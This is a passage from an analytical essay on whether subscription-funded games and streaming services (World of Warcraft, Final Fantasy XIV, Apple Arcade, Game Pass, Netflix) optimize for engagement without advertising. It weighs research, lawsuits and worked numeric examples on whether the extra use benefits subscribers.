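Suppose a game has 300 hours of content, a subscription costs 50 cents a day, and players cancel when they have seen everything.

| | Three hours a day | Two hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Days until the content runs out | 100 | 150 |
| Total hours played | 300 | 300 |
| Total fees | $50 | $75 |

The slower player pays 50% more for the same content. In the lifetime-value formula, churn therefore rises with daily hours, so an extra hour of play loses the company money even if it costs nothing to serve. Real players also stay for their friends, and may get bored and leave long before they have seen everything. Still, the example shows why a company might want people to play on many days but only briefly on each.

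Designers can stretch a game by making rewards slower to earn or by limiting how often players can earn them. Suppose a set of armor costs 3,600 tokens and players earn 90 tokens an hour. A player who plays 20 hours a week gets the armor after 40 hours, or two weeks. If the designers double its price, she needs 80 hours over four weeks. If they instead keep the price and let her earn no more than 450 tokens a week, she needs 40 hours spread over eight weeks. The weekly limit quadruples the time she has to stay subscribed to get the armor without adding any hours of play.

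World of Warcraft generally lets a character collect a given reward from its hardest group battles only once a week, and Final Fantasy XIV caps weekly earnings of a currency that buys some of its best equipment. Both games also have tasks that give a bonus once a day. Players who skip a day lose that day's bonus, which encourages them to log in even when they don't much feel like playing. This would raise a company's count of days played but might add very little to its count of hours.

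New content also arrives on a schedule. Yoshida told Wray, in *Final Fantasy XIV, Designing Success and Future Thinking*, that his team aims for a major update every three and a half months and a large expansion every two years. The schedule partly reflects how fast a studio can work, since players get through content much faster than designers can make it.

### The rested bonus

Blizzard once tried to discourage people from playing World of Warcraft for more than a few hours at a time. Rob Pardo, then its head of game design, described the attempt in a 2010 talk summarized in Engadget's *Rob Pardo speaks about Blizzard game design* (2010). Players earn experience points, which raise their character's level. In an early test version, the rate at which they earned points gradually fell to half the longer they played in one session.

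The test players hated it. Pardo's team responded by doubling both the number of points needed to reach the highest level and the rate at which players earned them. The rate now began at 200% and fell to 100%.

Suppose a level originally took 1,000 points, which a fresh player earned in an hour and a tired one in two. After the change, the level took 2,000 points, but a fresh player earned 2,000 an hour and a tired one 1,000, so their times stayed the same. Pardo said players applauded the change, although only the presentation differed. Psychology of Games' *Framing and World of Warcraft's Rest System* (2010) compares it to a conference that renames its late registration fee an early registration discount.

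In the released game, the bonus builds up while a character is logged out, so players progress faster after a few days off. This helps them catch up after a break and spreads the same progress over more days. We can't tell from Pardo's account whether Blizzard wanted shorter sessions for the players' sake or to make the game last longer, since either aim would lead to the same design. Either way, a subscription company deliberately discouraged long sessions, which would make little sense if it were simply trying to maximize hours played.

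A feature's popularity is also a poor guide to what it does. The players rejected a rule and then welcomed it, though it affected their progress the same way both times.

The bonus stops mattering once a character reaches the highest level. Pardo called it a myth that players would quit at that point. Blizzard assumed that anyone who had enjoyed the game for that long would want to play it again. In Engadget's paraphrase, he said the designer's challenge was to keep players "jumping through the correct hoops, while making those hoops fun".

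### A model of when people play

In *How Should Firms Manage Excessive Product Use?* (2019), marketing professors Yulia Nevskaya and Paulo Albuquerque studied whether a subscription game could earn more from less intensive play. The first time Nevskaya tried World of Warcraft, she started at seven in the evening and lost track of time until four in the morning, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Using ‘World of Warcraft’ to cut gamer screen time, increase maker revenue*.

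Nevskaya and Albuquerque used data from a program that logged on to the game's server every five to ten minutes and recorded which characters were present, their level and the area they were in. They took a random sample of 402 players with nearly 15,000 sessions between them, or about 37 each. More than two thirds showed signs of habitual play, averaging 100.8 minutes a day. With a subscription price of about 50 cents a day, they paid roughly 30 cents per hour of play.

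Nevskaya and Albuquerque then built a model of when people start and stop playing. It uses continuous time, so a player can start or stop at any moment. A model that treated each day as a single decision could not represent a player who logs off at nine and is back by half past. In the simplest continuous-time model, someone who is playing logs off at a constant rate *λ*, and the average session lasts 1/*λ*. If *λ* is 0.5 per hour, sessions average two hours. If *λ* rises to 0.6, the average falls to one hour and 40 minutes.

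Nevskaya and Albuquerque's own, more detailed model accounts for how players respond to rewards and new content, and for how they differ in experience and in how much they play with others. It also includes a "habituated state" of heavy play, in which the two researchers consider the risk of addiction highest.

After fitting the model to the records, the researchers used it to calculate how players would behave if the game's rules changed. They tried delaying rewards so that people had to play longer to earn them, limiting each person to two hours a day, and occasionally showing players a notice with how long they had been playing and a suggestion to take a break.

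| Simulated change | Sessions | Habitual play | Subscriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later rewards | Shorter | Less | Longer |
| Two-hour daily limit | Shorter | Less | Longer |
| Break notices | Accounts differ | More | Longer |

Later rewards and the daily limit both made players use up content more slowly, which kept them subscribed for longer. The model therefore predicts that the company would earn more revenue and players would spend a smaller share of their time on the game. Nevskaya called this "a win-win outcome for both the firm and consumers".

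The notices backfired because they could interrupt someone who hadn't had enough. A player who stops at that point may come back soon and strengthen the habit. The two universities' articles both describe more habitual play, but they differ on session length. Washington University in St. Louis reports shorter but more frequent sessions and a significant rise in total playing time for a large group of players. INSEAD Knowledge's *Making the Online World Less Addictive*, which Nevskaya and Albuquerque wrote themselves, reports longer sessions of intensive play.

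The notices also lengthened subscriptions, which is a problem for the claim about better use. A company that judged the notices by retention would keep them and could say they protect players, even though they increased the behavior they were meant to prevent.

These are predictions from a model. Blizzard didn't impose a two-hour limit on anyone, and the model can't show how players would feel about one. Some would probably resent it, since some of the test players hated Blizzard's original rest system. In the 300-hour example, each player who stays under a two-hour limit pays $75 in fees instead of $50, but the company earns less overall if more than a third of players quit as soon as it announces the limit.

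The records also cover only one game and don't show who was paying, so the predicted effect on subscriptions depends on how the model links playing to paying. If Blizzard alone had limited play, players could have spent the rest of the evening on another game and perhaps moved their subscription there. Switching games wouldn't get them around a government limit on all games, like the one China was pressing companies to adopt for players under 18 when the study came out.

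The articles give the direction of these effects but not their size, though INSEAD Knowledge gives figures for some of the model's other results. Delaying new content by two months lowers participation by about 2%, but participation recovers soon after the content arrives. Long-standing players who belonged to a guild, a group that plays together, were up to 20% more active than those who didn't. Guild members also got through 10% more content. Some of that difference may be because keen players are more likely to join guilds, but it suggests that friends, like rewards, can keep people playing. A company that wants longer subscriptions may therefore benefit from guilds, even though they make players use up content faster.

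### Telling players to take a break

Final Fantasy XIV is the best-known case of a subscription game whose director encourages players to take breaks. According to Kotaku, the director, Yoshida, has encouraged breaks between major updates. He told Wray that the game is "not about forcing players to keep playing the game consistently". Players can finish a major update, play other games and catch up easily when they return.

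He repeated the point in 2021, when many World of Warcraft players were moving to his game. In PC Gamer's *Final Fantasy 14's game director doesn't like the drama*, he criticized fans who attack others for taking a break, and called it "wonderful" that his own players were leaving to try Amazon's rival game New World. He doesn't explicitly tell anyone to cancel in these interviews, but a player who pays monthly and plans to be away for two months has an obvious reason to cancel.

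A player who subscribes for one month after each major update pays for about 3.4 months a year, or 17 months over five years. That is more than the 12 months paid for by someone who plays without a break, burns out after a year and never returns, but far less than the 60 months paid for by someone who would have stayed throughout. Encouraging breaks therefore earns Square Enix more only if it prevents enough people from leaving for good, or if grateful players bring in enough new ones.

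Ordinary retention figures wouldn't show this benefit. Monthly churn counts every break as a lost subscriber, and a two-month A/B test would probably end before most of those players came back. Square Enix would have to follow players across several updates to find out whether the policy worked.

Yoshida's approach is still a way of getting people to come back. He compares an online game to a theme park, where someone who rode the roller coaster last time can try the merry-go-round next time, and says the variety "repeatedly engages players". The game also has less relaxed features, such as daily bonuses and weekly caps. It can demolish a player's house if the owner doesn't visit for 45 days, which gives homeowners a reason to keep paying through a break.

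The evidence that encouraging breaks is good for business is weak. Kotaku credits the practice with preventing burnout and notes that Final Fantasy XIV had become the most profitable game in its series, but the game was also benefiting from a generous free trial, excitement about an expansion and World of Warcraft's troubles. MeinMMO has since reported that the game is losing players. This doesn't show that encouraging breaks was a mistake, since the decline followed the end of the game's first long storyline and breaks were also encouraged while the game was growing.

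Square Enix still charges a subscription for Final Fantasy XIV. When it released the game on Nintendo's Switch 2, it let people play for free to help keep the servers stable, but that offer ended in September 2026, according to Madnani's *Final Fantasy XIV free subscription period for Switch 2 ends*. Yoshida, the game's director, now wants to adapt it to people with less free time. In Automaton's *Final Fantasy 14 director Yoshi-P is "rethinking the game from zero"*, he imagines the game asking players when they log in, "Do you only have two hours to play today?", and then suggesting what to do. If a short session feels worthwhile, busy people have less reason to cancel, so the company could have more subscribers without needing them to play longer.

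### Apple Arcade's search for engagement

Apple Arcade launched in September 2019 at $4.99 a month after a one-month free trial. Its games had no ads or in-app purchases, according to MacRumors' *Apple Canceling Some Apple Arcade Game Contracts to Focus on Hit Games*. It therefore comes close to a pure test of the belief that charging a subscription fee removes a company's incentive to pursue engagement.

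On June 30, 2020, Bloomberg reported that Apple had canceled contracts for several games in development. The report, reprinted by BusinessWorld as *Apple cancels some arcade games in strategy shift to keep subscribers*, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said an Apple Arcade producer told some developers on calls in mid-April that their games lacked the "engagement" Apple wanted. According to them, Apple increasingly wanted games that would keep people hooked, so that they would stay subscribed after the free trial. The producer gave Grindstone, a puzzle game by Capybara Games with many levels, as an example.

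Apple didn't confirm this explanation. It told Bloomberg that it had always planned to change the Apple Arcade lineup in response to subscriber feedback. Bloomberg's sources said Apple paid the studios for completed work and offered to work with them on future games that met the new requirements.

The reported motive makes commercial sense. Apple had spent between $1 million and $5 million on each of several games. To recover $3 million spent on a game, it needs about 600,000 monthly fees, before any other costs. A subscriber can finish a five-hour story during the free month and leave without paying, while a puzzle game with hundreds of levels may last her well into the paid months. Apple had also begun offering a second free month, which Bloomberg took as a sign that many people weren't staying.

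If the sources are right, Apple canceled games for its ad-free subscription service because people wouldn't play them enough. This contradicts the claim that subscription services have no incentive to optimize for engagement. The canceled games may not have been better for players than the ones Apple chose, since a game can also fail to hold people's attention because it is dull.

Apple's payments give studios the same incentive. mobilegamer.biz's *Inside Apple Arcade*, which 9to5Mac (2024) summarized that February, quotes several unnamed developers who described an upfront fee for new games, plus a share of a "bonus pool" that depends on "qualifying sessions". Apple hadn't told them what counts as a qualifying session, but one developer believed it depended on whether someone opened the game, how long they played and how often they came back.

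Suppose each qualifying session earns a studio five cents. A story that takes five sessions to finish brings in 25 cents per player, and a puzzle game that someone opens 60 times brings in $3. The studio has good reason to make the puzzle game, or to split its story into daily episodes, even though the player pays the same fee.

This matters most for older App Store games that Apple adds to the service without their ads or in-app purchases. One developer said these games earn no upfront fee, so their income comes entirely from the bonus pool. According to mobilegamer.biz, this favors games that people play for months and makes short, story-based games unlikely to earn a decent return. The site also reports that these short games have been gradually disappearing from Apple Arcade, although Apple's growing preference for family games based on well-known brands could explain part of that.

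The developers also said that bonus payments had been falling since about October 2020 and that Apple had cut its upfront fees. Lower upfront fees make a studio's income more dependent on sessions. Netflix, which includes games in its video subscription, reportedly pays most developers upfront with no bonus for use. These developers still have to please Netflix to get another contract, but they don't lose money when a player finishes a game and moves on.

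### Game Pass and the cost of an hour

Xbox Game Pass is a much larger service, with more than 35 million subscribers in mid-2025 (Valentine, 2026, *Xbox Game Pass Lost 'Millions Of Subscribers' After 2025 Price Hike*). That fall, Microsoft raised the price of its top plan by 50%, to $30 a month. Matthew Ball, Xbox's chief strategy officer, said the service lost millions of subscribers because of the increase (Hales, 2026, *Xbox "lost millions of subscribers"*).

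A 50% increase raises total fees unless more than a third of the people paying it leave, so losing millions of subscribers may not by itself have made the increase unprofitable. But people who leave Game Pass may also buy fewer Xbox games and in-game items. A price rise can also prompt subscribers who rarely play to reconsider a payment they had stopped thinking about.

In April 2026, Microsoft cut the price to $22.99. Asha Sharma, the new head of Xbox, wrote in a memo that the service had grown too expensive and would eventually become "a more flexible system", according to Miami Herald's *Microsoft Announces Major Price Changes to Xbox Game Pass* (2026). New Call of Duty games, which subscribers used to get on release day, will now join the service about a year later, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Xbox is cutting Game Pass prices*.

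Microsoft paid $68.7 billion in 2023 for Activision Blizzard, which makes Call of Duty and World of Warcraft. If Microsoft wanted only to maximize hours on Game Pass, it would be unlikely to hold back Call of Duty, one of the world's most popular series. But Microsoft can also sell Call of Duty at full price, and it may lose a sale when a subscriber plays the game for no extra charge. Extra hours on Game Pass are therefore worth less to Microsoft when they replace a separate purchase.

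Xbox revenue from content and services fell by 2% in the quarter that ended in September 2026, and Microsoft named Game Pass as one of the causes (Scarr, 2026, *Microsoft Reports XBOX Game Pass Decline as Gaming Services Revenue Falls 2%*). Either a lower price or fewer subscribers would reduce revenue, so the decline doesn't show whether people were playing less.

Microsoft's treatment of cloud gaming is more revealing. Most Game Pass subscribers can download a game and run it on their own console or computer, which costs Microsoft very little per hour. Cloud games run on Microsoft's servers and stream to the player as video, so every hour uses expensive hardware. In 2026, Microsoft announced that it would limit cloud play to between 5 and 15 hours a month and sell additional time, according to GamesRadar+'s *Microsoft invents new level of 'own nothing and like it'*. It did not limit play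 of downloaded games.

If an hour of cloud play cost Microsoft 30 cents, someone who played 60 hours a month would use up $18 of her $22.99 fee. A 15-hour limit would reduce that to $4.50. PC Gamer's *Microsoft announces cap on Xbox Cloud Gaming hours for Game Pass subscribers* reports that Microsoft acknowledged most subscribers don't use cloud gaming much, so the limit affects only a minority. But the extra hours those subscribers play cost Microsoft the most and probably do the least to keep them subscribed.

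Selling extra time reverses the incentive once a subscriber has used the 15 hours included in her plan. Each included hour she plays costs Microsoft money, but each extra hour earns money if its price is higher than the cost of serving it.

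## Rule out advertising as the cause

Netflix has sold ads since November 2022, and Spotify has done so since its launch in 2008. Both can sell more ads when people spend more hours on their services, so evidence that they optimize for engagement may not show that a company funded only by subscriptions would do the same. Netflix's earlier behavior can help rule out advertising as the cause, because it streamed films and series for more than 15 years without ads.

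### How much the two companies earn from ads

Netflix and Spotify get only a small share of their revenue from advertising, compared with 98% at Meta. Netflix told shareholders in January 2026 that it had earned just over $1.5 billion from ads in 2025, about 3% of its $45.2 billion revenue. It expected ad revenue to roughly double in 2026, which would bring the share to about 6%. Spotify earned about €1.8 billion of its €17.2 billion revenue from ads in 2025, or 11%, according to its annual report, even though more than 460 million people used the free version.

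Ads can create a sizable incentive even when they bring in a small share of revenue, because ad income grows with every hour watched. Netflix members watch roughly 190 billion hours a year. If $3 billion of ad revenue comes from members who do a third of that viewing, Netflix earns nearly five cents in ad revenue from each hour they watch. In the earlier example with invented numbers, an extra hour was worth 10.7 cents to a $15 service because it reduced churn. The same calculation gives 5.7 cents for an $8 plan, so ads could nearly double the incentive to add hours on that plan. This fits the weaker-incentive claim, but even without ads, Netflix would still have a reason to add hours.

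### What Netflix did before it sold ads

The table lists what Netflix did to encourage or measure viewing, and how it later built its ad business. An "event" is a recorded action, such as a pause, a search or a click.

| Year | What Netflix did |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Introduced autoplay of the next episode, on by default |
| 2013 | Wrote that its apps should "collect as many user events as possible" |
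| 2015 | Judged new algorithms by hours watched and cancellations, and recorded 550 billion events a day |
| 2016 | Began playing previews automatically, and published a "Binge Scale" of series that members "devour" or "savor" |
| 2017 | Announced that 8.4 million members had at some point finished a season within 24 hours of its release |
| 2022 | Launched its ad plan |
| 2024 | Let advertisers buy space through automated systems run by Google and The Trade Desk |
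| 2025 | Let advertisers match their own customer data with Netflix's and use data from the brokers Experian and Acxiom |

Several of these dates come from *Texas's Original Petition and Application for Temporary and Permanent Injunctions* (2026), which opened the state's lawsuit against Netflix. Every entry about getting people to watch more comes before the ad plan, and the later entries are about selling ads. Netflix therefore didn't need ad revenue to optimize for engagement.

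Advertising may still have made Netflix pursue engagement harder. In April 2024, Netflix told shareholders that it would stop reporting subscriber numbers every quarter from 2025, and called time spent its "best proxy for customer satisfaction". This made engagement more prominent in its reports to investors, about a year and a half after the ad plan began. But Netflix had been using hours to judge its product for years, and a company whose subscriber growth is slowing has reasons unrelated to ads to draw attention to a different figure. Netflix hasn't published anything that would let outsiders compare how much weight it gave to hours before and after 2022.

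The timing test doesn't work for Spotify, which has always had both subscriptions and ads.

### Reed Hastings on sleep and advertising

Reed Hastings's best-known remark about Netflix wanting people's time also predates its ads. While discussing rivals such as Amazon on an earnings call in April 2017, Hastings, then chief executive, said that people who get addicted to a Netflix show stay up late to watch it, and that "we're competing with sleep, on the margin."

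Netflix earned nothing from ads when Hastings told investors that late nights were a source of additional viewing. He was arguing that people had enough time for several streaming services to grow, and wasn't announcing a plan to keep anyone awake.

For years, Reed Hastings promised that Netflix would not carry ads. In 2015 he said, "No advertising coming onto Netflix. Period." On an earnings call in January 2020, he argued that Google, Facebook and Amazon dominated online advertising because they combined so much data about people. He said Netflix would instead be a "safe respite", with "none of the controversy around exploiting users with advertising".

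The two remarks don't contradict each other. In 2020 Hastings was comparing how companies use personal data and sell ads, and he didn't promise that Netflix would try to take up less of people's time. A listener could easily have heard such a promise, however, because people who defend subscriptions commonly assume that a service without ads doesn't compete for attention.

In April 2022, when Netflix reported its first quarterly loss of subscribers in more than a decade, Hastings said he was now open to a cheaper plan with ads. Netflix launched one that November.

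### The Texas and Florida lawsuits

Two states have since sued Netflix over the change. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sued on May 11, 2026, according to Washington Examiner's *Ken Paxton sues Netflix for ‘spying’ on users and tracking data* (2026). Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued on September 9 (Stan, 2026, *Florida sues Netflix, alleging it built its ad business on families’ data*). The two complaints are nearly identical, according to MediaPost's *Florida Accuses Netflix Of Privacy 'Bait-And-Switch'*.

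Both states allege that Netflix promised a refuge from advertising and data collection, but recorded detailed information about families' viewing and used it to build an ad business. They also allege that it designed the service to be addictive. Texas says autoplay is on by default even on kids profiles, which Netflix says are for children 12 and under. Florida says autoplay undermines parents' control and removes "the natural breaking points" at which a child might stop watching.

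Texas wants a court to make Netflix turn autoplay off by default on children's profiles and is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Texas sues Netflix over secret data harvest from kids and consumers* (2026). Florida is seeking penalties and the deletion of some of the data.

Netflix says the Texas suit "lacks merit and is based on inaccurate and distorted information" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Netflix Faces Texas Lawsuit Over Alleged Surveillance of Children*, 2026). It says the Florida suit also lacks merit and that it will fight the case in court.

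If the states are right about Netflix's motives, the dates in the table are weaker evidence than they seem. A company that secretly planned to sell ads might have spent years trying to increase viewing hours and collecting data as an investment in future ad sales. Texas calls the launch of the ad-supported plan a "deliberate choice to cash in" on the trust Netflix had built up.

Netflix is unlikely to have been planning for years to sell ads. When it launched its ad-supported plan in 2022, it used Microsoft's advertising technology, and it didn't switch to its own in the United States until April 2025. A company that had spent a decade preparing to sell ads would probably have had its own system ready. Netflix also had an immediate use for the data in recommending shows. The 2013 post that Texas quotes about collecting as many events as possible was about the design of Netflix's recommender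 system.

Subscription fees could also explain the conduct alleged on kids profiles. Netflix says it doesn't use children's behavior to target ads on those profiles. Texas doesn't claim that it does, but objects that Netflix records the same behavior on kids profiles as on adults' profiles. If autoplay on kids profiles earns Netflix money, much of it may come from parents who keep paying because their children watch. Texas alleges that Netflix profits from longer viewing through "retained subscriptions" as well as through data.

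Texas supports its claims about autoplay partly with the experiment by Schaffner and colleagues, who studied only adults. It also relies on a 2018 study, cited in their paper, as evidence that autoplay reduces children's control over their own viewing. The state's evidence about Netflix comes largely from public talks, blog posts and letters to shareholders. If the state obtains internal documents in either case, they could show whether Netflix changed its recommender's objective once it began selling ads.

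That may not happen in Texas. In June, Netflix's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a Collin County court has no jurisdiction over decisions that executives made in California (Next TMT, *Netflix and OpenAI become the latest Big Tech companies sued*, 2026). They also argue that users can easily turn autoplay off. Paxton is about to leave office and had dropped several high-profile lawsuits by late November (Koski, *Texas AG Ken Paxton drops several high-profile lawsuits*, 2026). His elected successor, Nathan Johnson, plans to review all of Paxton's suits (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office*, 2026). Neither state has yet proved its allegations in court.

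### Services that never sold ads

Services without ads provide a check that doesn't depend on what Netflix was planning. Apple Arcade has never had ads, yet Apple reportedly canceled games because they weren't engaging enough. World of Warcraft and Final Fantasy XIV reward daily logins, but they are a weaker test because they also sell items.

Peloton is an example outside entertainment. When it prepared to go public in 2019, it earned its money mainly from exercise equipment and monthly subscriptions. It told investors that it tracked how many workouts each subscriber did because engagement was the leading indicator of retention. Netflix counted hours for the same reason, although few people would object to a company encouraging them to exercise.

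The games also suggest that funding affects which kind of use a company wants. A subscription game can benefit when players take breaks, whereas a game that showed an ad every few minutes would lose money whenever someone logged off. Without ads, a company may therefore still optimize for engagement, but aim to increase the number of days or months people use the product rather than the number of hours.

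### Other reasons to pursue engagement

If companies optimize for engagement even without ads, they must have other reasons. Renewals are one, but investors, competition and the ease of measuring use could also matter. Those last three would remain if a company replaced ads with fees.

Investors expect revenue to grow. Once most interested households have subscribed, growth has to come from higher prices, fewer cancellations or new income such as ads, all of which are easier to achieve when people use the product often. Companies can also reassure investors between price rises by publishing usage figures. In 2017, Netflix announced that its members were watching more than 140 million hours a day.

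But the BBC, which has no shareholders, also reports how much time people spend with it each week, and its iPlayer service can start the next program automatically. It shows no ads in Britain, where it gets most of its money from a license fee that households must pay to watch live television or iPlayer. The BBC has to persuade the public that the fee is worth paying, and heavy use helps it do so. Pressure from shareholders may make companies pursue engagement harder, but it can't be the only cause.

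Nearly every entertainment company competes for people's leisure time. Netflix told shareholders in January 2019 that it competed with the video game Fortnite more than with HBO, and often lost. Someone who spends every evening playing Fortnite, which is free, has less reason to keep paying for Netflix. Competition for time is therefore part of the incentive that subscription fees create. Losing a subscriber's time matters to Netflix mainly because she may then cancel, whereas an ad-funded company loses revenue as soon as she spends less time on it.

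The ease of measuring use can influence a company even when its managers want something else. Hours are much easier to record and test than satisfaction or retention, so engineers who need an answer within weeks will tend to use hours, whether the company is funded by ads, fees or donations.

Use is easy to measure, but that doesn't explain why companies treat more of it as better. Netflix could use its viewing records to learn how to help people choose a film faster or stop watching when they had planned to. Companies count an increase in use as a success because they expect it to bring in money or believe it means people are happier. Measuring use helps them act on that belief, but also makes it harder for them to notice when it is wrong.

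### What a clean comparison would need

Comparing Netflix members who have ads with those who don't isn't enough to show how much advertising adds to the push for engagement. Members who choose the cheaper plan with ads may have less money or more free time. Ads also interrupt viewing, which could reduce hours watched even if Netflix were trying harder to increase them. And if the same recommender serves both groups, the comparison can't show how ad revenue affects the way Netflix tunes it.

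A clean experiment would randomly assign people to see ads or not, at the same price. Within each group, it would also randomly assign each person to one of two recommenders, one the company tuned to maximize revenue from fees and one it tuned to maximize revenue from fees and ads combined. The table gives invented results in hours watched per month.

| | Tuned for fees | Tuned for fees and ads |
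|---|---|---|
| People who see no ads | 42 | 44 |
| People who see ads | 38 | 40 |

In this example, tuning for ads adds two hours, while the interruptions take away four. An ordinary comparison would find 42 hours for an ad-free service tuned for fees and 40 for an ad-funded one tuned for ads. Someone relying on it could conclude that the ad-funded company pushed engagement less, when it pushed harder.

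The test would have to run through several renewals so that people had time to cancel. Autoplay and notifications would also need separate versions, since a company could change those instead of its recommender. Even then, the experiment would miss any effect of advertising on which shows Netflix makes, because every group would choose from the same catalog.

Published experiments cover part of this design. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Huang, Reiley and Riabov, 2018) reports an experiment that varied the number of ads almost 35 million listeners heard on the music service Pandora over 21 months. People who heard more ads listened less, and more of them paid for the ad-free version. This supports the second effect in the table, that ads reduce use.

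Facebook keeps a random group of users who never see ads. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) offered 53,166 people, some from that group and some ordinary users, money to stop using Facebook for a while. They found no significant difference in how much the two groups valued Facebook. But the experiment removed only the ads, and the ad-free users were still on a service designed to earn money from advertising.

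No company appears to have published an experiment that also varies the goal its algorithms are tuned for. Netflix has the subscribers and the testing system to run one, but its ad-free members may no longer be a clean comparison group. Texas alleges that Netflix also uses ad-free members' data for advertising, an inference from 2025 changes to the company's privacy policy. If so, their viewing has some value to the ad business even though they never see an ad.

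## Ask whether the extra use is worth having

Netflix tried to increase viewing before it sold ads, but that doesn't show the extra viewing was bad for its members. Someone who accepts that subscription companies optimize for engagement can still argue that their subscribers benefit.

### The argument from free cancellation

Subscribers can cancel at any time, so someone who keeps paying $15 a month for Netflix probably gets at least $15 worth of enjoyment from it. When better recommendations lead her to watch more and stay subscribed longer, Netflix has earned the extra fees by giving her something she wants. This holds even if the company is greedy, because it still has to make its service worth the price.

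An ad-funded company doesn't have to pass this test, because it earns money from an hour of use even if the user wouldn't have paid anything for it. Netflix is also easier to leave than Instagram, because nobody loses touch with friends by canceling it. Staying with Netflix is therefore better evidence that people enjoy it than staying on Instagram is.

The argument also counts against the view that long hours are harmful in themselves. Watching a drama they love for three hours may be the best part of someone's day, and a critic who disagrees needs more evidence than the number of hours.

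### When people watch more than they planned

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for this way of inferring what people want from what they choose. The main objection is that people may decide in the moment to spend an hour in a way they wouldn't have planned, and later wish they had spent it differently.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to a party host who sees that a guest has finished a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away. In their model, the platform wants to make users happy but can see only how long they stay. Any harm therefore comes from misreading users, and would occur even without ads.

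The user in the model has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and only the reflective side's benefits count as her welfare. Suppose she is watching a series. Each episode is worth *v* to her on average until she has had enough, and costs her *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each episode, she still wants more with probability *q*. But with probability *p*, her impulsive side goes straight on to the next episode before her reflective side can decide. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* "moreishness". The average number of episodes she watches, *T*, and her average welfare, *S*, are

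*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first part of each formula covers the episodes she wants, and the second covers those she watches after she has had enough. The table shows the results when *v* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.5.

| Moreishness, *p* | Episodes per session | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

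Raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 makes her sessions 50% longer and leaves her 25% worse off. A company that judged the change by hours watched would count it as a success. When *p* reaches 0.8, she watches three times as much as she wants and gains nothing overall. Above that, her reflective side stops her from opening the service.

The model has no subscription fee. If we add one equal to 2 units of welfare per session, she keeps paying only while *S* is at least 2. *p* can then rise to at most two thirds, at which point she watches four episodes. The fee prevents the six-episode sessions, but she can still end up watching twice as much as she wants.

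More engagement can also make her better off. Suppose that the more moreish a show is, the better it is, so that *v* is 3 + *p*. Her welfare then rises from 4 to a peak of about 4.17 when *p* is 0.29, and falls after that.

She can also be worse off even if her self-control never fails. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. If *q* rises from 0.5 to 0.75 while *v* falls from 3 to 1.8, and *p* is zero, she watches four episodes instead of two, but her welfare falls from 4 to 3.2. A service that counts hours could therefore favor padded series.

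A company can't tell from session lengths alone which of these things is happening. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how they feel about the time they just spent. In the model, once sessions pass a certain length, further increases in length leave users happier if *q* is higher than *p*, and less happy if *p* is higher. A streaming service could run this test by surveying members after short and long viewing sessions.

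### What renewal can correct

Users decide on reflection whether to renew, so a subscription company has a reason not to make its product too moreish. But each renewal is a single decision about a whole month of use.

Suppose a subscriber watches 40 hours a month. She enjoys 25 of them, which are worth $2 each to her, and regrets the other 15, each of which does her $1 of harm through lost sleep or missed plans. The month is worth $35 to her, so she renews at $15. The company could get her to watch another 20 hours that she regrets just as much, and the month would still be worth the $15 she pays. Her renewal shows that the service as a whole is worth its price to her, but she may still wish she had watched less.

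She also has to judge the month from memory, and a series she loved may stand out more than several evenings when she went to bed late. Often she doesn't decide at all. Subscribers to the services that Einav and colleagues studied were much more likely to cancel in months when a replaced card forced them to decide whether to renew. In *Discussion*, his conference slides about their study, Strulov-Shlain concludes that many subscribers, perhaps most, wouldn't sign up again if their subscription suddenly ended. He adds that how bad this is depends on why they don't cancel.

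A forced decision doesn't seem to change this for long. NBER's *Consumer Inattention and Subscription Renewals*, a summary of the same research, describes subscribers whose cards were due for replacement a year after they joined. The share still paying dropped at that point, then returned to its earlier trend.

Some of these subscribers may hardly use the service, but a heavy viewer who never reconsiders the fee isn't using renewal to judge whether her viewing is worth the time either. Renewal therefore protects subscribers from a service worth less than its fee, if they notice, but does little to protect them from a good service that takes up more of their time than they want.

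### How much use people would rather avoid

Researchers have measured this kind of overuse most carefully for social media. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) used an app to record the phone use of 1,933 American adults in 2020. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day.

One randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 89% set limits below their previous use on at least some days. Their use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people would have given up $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks.

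The researchers paid another randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. This group used the apps 56 minutes less a day during the three weeks of payments. In the fourth to sixth weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 12 minutes less a day, which suggests that social media use is partly a habit.

Allcott and colleagues combined these results in a model where people value each hour of use more in the moment than they would in advance. They estimated this temptation at $1.09 an hour. Removing it would reduce use by about 24 minutes a day if use weren't habit-forming. But using an app today makes people want it more later, so the full effect is 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use.

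Random assignment and phone records make this a strong design, though the 31% depends on the model as well as the experiment. The model predicts that the effect of the limits will grow as habits fade, but it shrank slightly. The researchers also guided people through setting limits, and everyone had chosen to join the study. However, adjusting the sample to better match American adults increased the estimated effect of temptation.

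*Digital Addiction* also estimates the cost of this overuse. Some of the extra time is almost worth having and some is worth up to $1.09 an hour less than the alternative, so the average loss is half of that. For 24.3 minutes a day, it comes to

½ × (24.3/60) × $1.09 = $0.22

or about $80 a year. The calculation leaves out habits and any lasting effect of reduced use, such as peace of mind or missing friends.

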